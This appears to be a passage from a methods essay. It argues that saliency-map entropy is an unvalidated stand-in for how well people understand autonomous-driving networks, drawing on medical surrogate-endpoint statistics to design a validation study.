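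Now the designer simplifies the map by deleting everything below half of the maximum, which leaves only the cyclist. If each object counts as one position, the entropy falls from 0.62 to zero, the best possible value. The simplification degree already includes a similar cut-off, so with ten equal objects this network would score 30, the same as if it ignored the van.

A passenger who sees only the cyclist highlighted will expect the car to move off once the cyclist has passed, but it will keep braking at 0.80. An engineer may conclude that the network has missed the van and spend a week looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The higher-entropy map would prevent both mistakes, provided the passenger and the engineer noticed the fainter spot on the van.

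### Predicting Pac-Man's next move

The Nagoya participants judged single moments, but driving involves a series of choices, each of which affects the next situation. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of sequential choice in a network that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man. The object saliency maps in the paper show how much the network's expected score would change if an object were missing. Their shading also shows whether the object attracts or repels the network.

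Forty people first watched five-second clips and judged whether three frames of saliency maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so reading such maps seems to take practice.

The participants then watched new clips that stopped just before an important move and predicted where Pac-Man would go. Half of them saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as saliency maps. A prediction was correct if it matched what the network did, so the task measured how well participants understood the network. The group with maps scored 58.0% and the group with screenshots 56.5%, which was not a significant difference. Given the published spread, the effect of the maps could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of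 9. That range includes the gain of under six points that Alqaraawi and colleagues found with image classifiers.

The results differed greatly between the ten scenes. In one of them, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some ordinary pellets. Three quarters of the people with screenshots expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of those with saliency maps correctly predicted that it would go down. In another scene, people with screenshots made significantly better predictions. None of these individual differences would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests, but the overall interaction between scene and type of picture was significant (p = 0.005).

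If the pattern is real, maps help most when the network does something a sensible person would not. The Nagoya action reproduction task would reward the wrong map in the cherry scene. Most people who see the whole screen say "left", so a map that uncovered the cherry would help them reproduce that answer and would score well, even though the network ignored the cherry.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because the maps lacked the walls of the maze and made the objects hard to identify. Iyer and colleagues also suspect that more training would have helped. They did not measure the sparsity of the maps, so we can't tell from their results whether simpler maps would have led to better predictions.

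### Trust, takeover and prediction in other driving studies

Other driving studies give further reason to measure understanding separately from ratings. *ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts crashes from a simulated highway, with explanations of what the car could have done differently beforehand. People rated these explanations as significantly more useful and more detailed than explanations that suggested no such changes, and felt more confident after seeing them, but they were no better at diagnosing and correcting the failures.

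How people feel about a display can also affect how they judge the car. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) found that people who disliked a visualisation also thought less of the vehicle's abilities. It also found signs of overtrust in automated vehicles. If a sparser saliency map instead makes the car seem more capable, people will rate the car higher even when its driving is unchanged. This could be dangerous for someone supervising the car, since a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), found that people with more trust in the automation paid less attention to monitoring.

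People's sense of what attention should look like is unreliable too. In *From Scene to Object* (2026), 20 people judged 120 heatmaps of where a driver was looking, half from real gaze and half generated by a network that predicts gaze. The participants took 88% of the generated maps for real and only 56% of the real ones. These maps describe a driver's gaze and don't explain a driving network, but the result is a reason for caution when people judge whether a network's attention looks human.

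Several recent studies measure trust or the decision to take over:

| Study | Participants | What they saw | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) | 206, online | Highway and suburban scenes with different amounts of information | Choice of action, including takeover; confidence, comfort and trust |
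| *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) | 45 experienced drivers | Difficult driving scenes, then an AI system's answers about them | Trust before and after |
| *What's Happening* (2025) | 20 volunteers | Automated drives without and then with an interface that explains the car's actions | Attitudes and trust before and after |

These studies cannot show whether a saliency map's simplicity can stand in for human judgement, because none compares maps of different simplicity. In *What's Happening*, everyone also experienced the drives without the interface first and the drives with it after a day's break, so getting used to the car could explain some of any increase in trust. A participant's choice to take over is more informative than a trust score, but only if the researcher knows whether the car would have failed.

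Two studies come closer to measuring understanding, though neither used saliency maps. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) started from a driver's wrong belief about why a real car behaved as it did. The researchers recreated the events for 120 people online and tested whether explanations in terms of concepts, such as a stopped vehicle ahead, made them reject that belief. They did not ask whether people agreed with the correct account, because the explanation practically stated it. They conclude that such explanations improve people's mental models. The same precaution would be sensible with saliency maps, since a viewer can report that a cyclist was highlighted without understanding why the car braked.

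*Nudge* (2024) counted how often passengers correctly predicted a car's next manoeuvre on the road. Thirty-five people rode with a hidden human driver and guessed at seven points, some with cues they could feel and some without. The researchers chose points where the view of the road did not reveal the route. Otherwise, passengers could have guessed most manoeuvres by looking out of the window, and a useful explanation would have seemed to add nothing.

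### From a still picture to a moving car

Results from image classifiers transfer poorly to driving partly because a classifier's image is still, while the saliency map of a moving scene changes with every frame. If the network gives a cyclist and a van almost equal weight, and the display shows only the stronger of the two, the bright spot may jump between them several times a second. Each displayed map has zero entropy, but the viewer sees flicker. The cause of an action may also be out of view by the time the network acts. A network that uses earlier frames may brake for a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a van, and a map of the current frame cannot highlight that pedestrian.

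Viewers also have little time. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in a second. Short viewing times favour simple maps, but the experiment with facial expressions found this advantage only at 33 milliseconds. Someone supervising a car must also watch the road, and no classifier experiment accounts for the attention that each glance at a map takes away from it. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of algorithmic explanations, that they don't account for how a supervisor's mental state changes during a drive.

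A driving network's output is usually continuous, unlike a classifier's label, which a participant can predict rightly or wrongly. A participant might correctly see that the car is following the left lane line and still not know whether the network will steer 3 degrees or 5. The difference matters because a heading error of one degree moves a car about 1.7 metres sideways over 100 metres. A saliency map shows where the network's evidence lies but not how far the wheel will turn. Zhang and colleagues left steering angles for future work because explanation experiments with them are difficult.

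How simple a map should be also depends on who reads it. An engineer looking for a fault can study one frame for an hour, and the faint spot on the van may be what she needs. A safety assessor has to know how often the network overlooks something across thousands of scenes, so a map that leaves out a hazard the network did use will make his count wrong. Passengers may want a much simpler map. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo et al., 2023), which tested explanations on the road, describes their value for people who take no part in the driving as a greater sense of control and less anxiety. One bright spot on the cyclist might achieve that very well, but a driver who is about to take over needs to see the van too. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes using saliency maps to direct a driver's attention to the important parts of a scene before a takeover. A map with a single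 bright spot could then be worse than no map, because it would draw the driver's eyes away from the other hazard.

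## What a validation study would have to show

Researchers testing a heart drug want to know whether it keeps patients alive, but finding out can take years and thousands of patients. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, which gives results sooner. A driving researcher who reports entropy in place of people's understanding is also using a surrogate endpoint, and medical statisticians have spent decades working out when such a substitution is safe.

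### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), describe a type of irregular heartbeat associated with an almost fourfold risk of dying from heart complications. The US regulator approved three new drugs that suppressed it, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. In a later trial of heart-attack patients, 63 died among those taking either of two of these drugs, compared with 26 in the matching placebo group. The irregular heartbeats did correlate with death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not save lives.

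Something similar could happen with driving networks. Suppose people understand networks with sparse maps better because those networks happen to follow simple rules. A designer then adds a training term that penalises diffuse maps. The term might simplify the network's rules, or it might move half of what the network uses into a branch that the map does not cover. The map's entropy falls either way, but people will understand the network better only if its rules became simpler.

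Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out what a surrogate must do. By his definition, a valid test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. This requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect. Prentice wrote the condition for death rates over time, but a simpler version fits driving networks. Let $Z$ be the design of the network and its map, $H$ the map's entropy and $U$ how well people understand the network. Then

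$$E(U \mid H, Z) = E(U \mid H),$$

which means that once we know the entropy, the design tells us nothing more about people's understanding. Entropy must also predict understanding, since otherwise a change in entropy would mean nothing for the viewer.

This condition is hard to meet because it fails whenever two designs differ in how faithful their maps are and that difference affects what viewers learn. In the brake-lamp example, a faithful map and an unfaithful one have the same entropy but can leave viewers with opposite ideas of what the car will do.

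Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, entropy might be valid for comparing networks that differ in one attention setting but not for comparing networks with different architectures.

Researchers often check Prentice's condition with a significance test. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a paper on multiple sclerosis, requires among other things that the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint is no longer significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small study can meet this requirement too easily because it finds few significant effects. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's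 criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### Scenes and networks

Statisticians now often check a surrogate at two levels, in individual patients and across whole trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer, where some patients who receive drugs before surgery have no cancer left when the surgeon operates. Among 11,955 patients, those with this response had less than half the risk of a later event such as relapse or death. But across the 12 trials these patients came from, a treatment's effect on the response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events.

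For driving, a scene corresponds to a patient, and a change in the network's design corresponds to a trial. An empty road gives a sparse map and also makes it easy to predict that the car won't brake. Low entropy can therefore correlate with correct predictions across scenes even if sparse maps don't help anyone. Buyse and colleagues describe the same problem with patients, since those at low risk tend to do well on both the surrogate and the final outcome.

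A measure can correlate perfectly with human performance within each group and still mislead about which group does better, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a graph. Suppose people correctly predict what network A will do in 85% of cases, minus 5 percentage points for each unit of entropy, and what network B will do in 70%, minus the same 5 points per unit. Within each network, entropy predicts people's performance perfectly from scene to scene. If the average entropy is 4 for A and 2 for B, people are right 65% of the time with A and 60% with B. A researcher who chose the network with lower entropy would pick B, although people predict A more accurately.

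### A claim that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that a vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even when it misrepresents the network. They want claims that an experiment could prove wrong, baselines for comparison, numbers instead of selected examples, and controlled experiments with people.

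They show how to strengthen a claim using neurons that respond to particular features. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function is untestable, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. Finding such neurons would prove little. A better claim predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that accuracy will fall in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and states what should happen if a rival explanation is correct.

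Like the claim about foundations, "low-entropy maps are more interpretable" can't be tested as stated. A testable version would be that halving a map's effective number of positions, with faithfulness unchanged, raises the share of braking decisions people predict correctly by at least 3 percentage points. If only faithfulness matters, predictions should instead improve with faithfulness at every level of entropy, and sparse maps that ignore the network should not help. The 3-point threshold is a judgement, and an ambitious one, since saliency maps added less than six points in the experiment with cats and horses. But the team must choose a threshold before it sees the data.

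### What participants do

Predicting braking is a good main task. Participants watch three seconds of driving with the saliency map laid over the video. The clip stops, and they say whether the car will brake within the next two seconds. The correct answer is what the network does, even where a good driver would do something else. The car brakes after half of the clips, so someone who always says "brake" scores 50%. The team should leave out clips that nearly everyone predicts correctly without a map, and include some in which the network does something odd.

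Another group of participants sees the same clips without maps. The outcome for each network is the difference in how well the groups predict its driving, because a network that drives much like a person is easy to predict without a map.

Engineers need a different task, such as spotting a fault. The team can train a known fault into some of the networks, for instance by leaving the brake lamp in view, and ask engineers which networks they would refuse to release and why. Kim and colleagues used a similar approach with their captioned pictures. The team should also collect ratings of trust and satisfaction, but analyse them separately.

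### Separating entropy from faithfulness

If sparse maps are also more faithful, a comparison of existing maps can't show which property helps people. The team can separate the two by editing maps. It covers each object in a frame in turn and records how much the network's braking changes. Suppose the changes for a cyclist, a van, a traffic light, a parked car and a billboard are in the proportion 8:4:2:1:1. Squaring these scores concentrates the map and taking their square roots spreads it out, but the objects keep the same ranking. Assigning the scores to the objects in reverse order makes the map unfaithful without changing its entropy.

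| Map | Cyclist | Van | Traffic light | Parked car | Billboard | Effective number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, concentrated | 74% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 2.2 |
| Faithful, spread out | 34% | 24% | 17% | 12% | 12% | 4.6 |
| Unfaithful, concentrated | 1% | 1% | 5% | 19% | 74% | 2.2 |
| Unfaithful, spread out | 12% | 12% | 17% | 24% | 34% | 4.6 |

The table treats each object as one position. In a real frame, the team would swap scores only between objects of similar size.

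If low entropy helps in itself, people should do better with the concentrated map in both the faithful and the unfaithful pair. Perhaps more likely, concentration strengthens the map's effect on people, so they would do better with a concentrated map when it is faithful and worse when it isn't. In that case, entropy alone could not stand in for understanding.

The separation is not perfect. In the concentrated map, the van is only a quarter as bright as the cyclist but has half the effect, so the map is faithful in order but not in proportion. If a network uses twenty things in a frame, a sparse map of that frame cannot be faithful.

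Edited maps show whether entropy can affect understanding, but to compare networks, the team also needs pairs of networks that share a base design. One network in each pair should have a change meant to simplify its maps, such as a bottleneck or an extra training term. Each pair then gives one change in entropy and one change in understanding. Medical researchers similarly validate a surrogate across trials, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains that each trial counts as a single data point.

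### Placebo maps

A map may help viewers just by directing their eyes to the road ahead, even if it contains no information about the network. Researchers can measure this effect with three kinds of placebo map. A random map has bright spots in random places. A shuffled map is a real map of the same network, taken from a different clip. A road-centre map has the same soft spot at the vanishing point in every frame. The researchers adjust the size of the spots in the random and road-centre maps until the entropy matches that of the real maps. Shuffled maps need no adjustment, because over the whole experiment they are the same set of maps as the real ones.

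Placebo maps can also make people worse at predicting an AI. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments on saliency maps, cites a study in which people who saw maps unrelated to the AI did worse than people who saw no map. Real maps may therefore beat placebo maps and still be no better than no map, which is another reason to include a group without maps.

If sparse placebos help viewers as much as sparse real maps do, viewers are not learning about the network from either. The placebo and the real map have the same entropy, so even a successful validation would apply only to maps that have already passed the randomisation test.

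### Fixing the measurements in advance

The team has to decide how to compute and draw the maps before it collects data. It could use the same perturbation method for all networks, on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. It would compute spatial entropy from the raw absolute scores of each frame and average over the clip. For file size, it would save each grid as an 8-bit grey PNG, with white for the map's highest score, using the same version of the same compressor throughout. Participants would see every map in the same colours and at the same opacity, unlike in the study by Kares and colleagues, where the display differed between methods.

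The team should also name one main metric and one main outcome. If it tests four metrics against three outcomes and no metric is related to any outcome, 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. Leavitt and Morcos warn that this kind of freedom to choose lets researchers find what they expect.

### People, scenes and networks

Some people are better at the task than others, some scenes are harder, and some networks are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to their maps. The analysis has to allow for all of this. For the answers given with maps, a suitable model is

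$$\operatorname{logit} P(y_{ijk}=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_N \bar H_j + \beta_S\,(H_{jk}-\bar H_j) + \gamma F_{jk} + u_i + v_j + w_k + x_{jk}.$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is 1 if participant $i$ correctly predicts network $j$ in scene $k$, and the logit function converts a probability into a number that can take any value. $H_{jk}$ is the entropy of the map, $\bar H_j$ the network's average entropy and $F_{jk}$ the map's faithfulness. The terms $u_i$, $v_j$ and $w_k$ allow participants, networks and scenes to differ, and $x_{jk}$ allows a scene to be unusually hard for one network.

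The claim that one network is more interpretable than another depends on $\beta_N$, and the precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of networks. The coefficient $\beta_S$ shows whether people do better in scenes where a network's maps are sparser than usual. A team can estimate $\beta_S$ quite precisely with only a few networks, but reporting it as the main result would not support a comparison between networks.

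### How many networks

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. For a true correlation $\rho$ across networks, a standard approximation gives the number of networks needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

The last column of the table gives the chance that, of two randomly chosen networks, the one with better entropy is also the one people understand better. This assumes both measures follow a bell curve.

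| True correlation | Networks needed | Power with six networks | Chance of picking the better-understood network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 16% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 32% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 72% | 86% |

Collecting more answers about the same six networks does little to help, because it makes each network's average more precise but still leaves the correlation with only six points. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses, but a correlation of 0.84 between two of their human measures was only just significant (p = 0.036), and one of 0.80 was not (p = 0.059).

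To see what those responses could have achieved, suppose that people's accuracy at predicting a network averages about 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across networks, and that its true correlation with entropy is 0.5. With 13,400 answers on six networks, the power to detect that correlation is about 15%. Spreading the same number of answers over 36 networks makes each network's average less precise but raises the power to about 73%. Similarly, Colin and colleagues found in a pilot study of single features that testing more features improved their estimates more than repeating the test on the same ones.

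The figure of 29 networks assumes that the team measures understanding without error. A more realistic plan has 20 people with maps and 20 without for each network, each seeing 30 clips drawn from a pool of several hundred. If people's abilities vary by 5 points and the benefit of the maps varies between networks by 4 points, noise weakens a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.39, and the study needs about 50 networks and 2,000 people. If the benefit varies by only 2 points, the study needs four times as many people. If each data point is a pair of networks, the network counts here refer to pairs. Fifty copies of one network with different random starting weights would not be enough, because they would cover almost none of the range that researchers want to compare.

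Detecting a correlation is also much easier than showing that it is strong. If a team observes a correlation of 0.5 across 29 networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* describes a far stricter standard, set by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments. IQWiG accepts a surrogate only if the interval's lower limit is above 0.85. If the upper limit is below 0.7, the validation has failed, and anything in between is unclear. A team that observed a correlation of 0.90 would need about 86 networks to meet this standard. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that the cut-offs are arbitrary, but a driving team would still have to choose some.

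### New networks and new scenes

A relation that fits the networks in the study may not hold for others. The team should leave the fitted equation unchanged and use it to predict people's performance on perhaps 20 more networks, preferably from other research groups. These should include architectures absent from the original set and networks trained to produce sparse maps, because the relation is most likely to fail for them. The scenes should come from different drives and a different city. Neighbouring frames of one drive are almost identical, so a random split of frames would mostly test the equation on scenes already used to fit it.

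The predictions have to be better than assuming the average human rating for every network. They should also be better than predictions from simple facts about the networks, such as how well they drive or what kind of data they learned from.

### Which results would settle the matter

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Design changes that lower entropy improve people's predictions by about the expected amount, in new networks too, and the correlation meets the strict standard | Using entropy in place of a human test, within the range tested |
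| Entropy helps to predict measured understanding even when the ratings are already known | Using entropy to corroborate ratings |
| People's predictions get clearly worse only when maps are very cluttered | Discarding cluttered maps, but not ranking the rest |
| The confidence interval excludes a gain of 3 points per halving of the effective positions, or understanding falls along with entropy | Rejecting the claim |
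| The confidence interval includes both a useful gain and no gain | No conclusion yet |

Entropy would have to meet a weaker requirement to corroborate human ratings than to replace them, but it would still fail that requirement if it measured only the tidiness that the ratings already reflect.

A single comparison that finds a clear difference in entropy but no detectable difference in people's understanding does not refute the proxy. In simulated cancer-screening trials with a valid surrogate, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found a significant effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but on deaths only 37% of the time. This problem is worse for driving networks, because a computer can measure entropy almost without error while people's predictions are noisy. To reject the proxy, the team needs an interval for the difference in understanding that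 is narrow enough to rule out a useful gain.

The limited use may be the most realistic hope. *Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* describes a model by Daniels and Hughes that relates a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the final outcome. For a design change that lowers entropy by $\Delta H$ and raises understanding by $\Delta U$, it becomes

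$$\Delta U = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1\,\Delta H + \varepsilon.$$

The surrogate is perfect if $\lambda_0$ is zero, $\lambda_1$ is nonzero, and the leftover term $\varepsilon$ never varies. If the surrogate is imperfect, researchers can still compute the surrogate threshold effect, which Weir and Taylor (2022, *Informed decision‐making*) describe as the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows a conclusion about the final outcome.

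Suppose that $\lambda_0$ is zero, that each halving of the effective number of positions adds 2 points to people's accuracy, and that $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For a team to be reasonably sure of any improvement, the expected gain must exceed $1.96 \times 2.5 = 4.9$ points. That takes about two and a half halvings, so the simpler map would have to cover less than a fifth as many positions as the other. The team could use entropy to reject a map that covers most of the street in favour of one that highlights a few objects, but not to choose between two fairly sparse maps.

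If understanding is the same for all reasonably sparse maps and falls only for very cluttered ones, a straight-line fit could hide this, and the cluttered maps alone may produce a respectable correlation. The team should therefore also fit a curve and check the correlation again without the most cluttered maps.

*Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for describing saliency methods, also warns about cluttered maps, but treats clutter as a matter of human perception, separate from whether the map responds to changes in the network. Fleming and DeMets accept a similarly limited role for surrogates in medicine, where a surrogate can help decide which drugs deserve a large trial but can rarely replace the trial.

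### The cost

The obvious objection is that hardly any team can afford such a study. Training or collecting more than 50 different driving networks would probably cost far more than paying online participants, and so would replacing those participants with engineers or safety drivers. Colin and colleagues paid $2.95 for a session of 10 to 13 minutes, or about $1,300 for roughly 440 participants. At that rate, 2,000 people would cost about $5,900 and 8,000 people about $23,600, before the recruitment platform's fees. A team that wants to evaluate one network would spend much less by testing it on 40 people.

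Researchers can reuse a validated proxy. The validation study needs about as many participants as 50 separate tests of single networks, so it saves human testing once others have used the result for more than 50 networks. Fifty is not many, since Lage and colleagues compared hundreds of models in a single project. In medicine, validating a proxy has sometimes been worth the effort. Buyse and colleagues used eight trials with 21,480 patients to validate survival without recurrence as a surrogate for overall survival after surgery for one type of breast cancer. It takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, compared with about 13 years for 20% to die, so the surrogate might halve the wait for a result.

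The reuse has limits, however. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an almost perfect surrogate, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 across ten trials, but a more recent analysis of 22 trials found only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened as more treatments became available after progression. A new architecture could weaken the link between entropy and understanding in the same way. Anyone who uses the proxy would therefore need to stay within the tested range of architectures, map methods, scenes and viewers, and occasionally test a new network with people to check that the relation still holds.

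No single team has to fund the whole validation study. Medical researchers usually validate surrogates by pooling trials that others ran for different reasons. Driving teams could do the same if they agreed on a common task and set of clips, and if each published the raw scores of its maps with every participant's answers.
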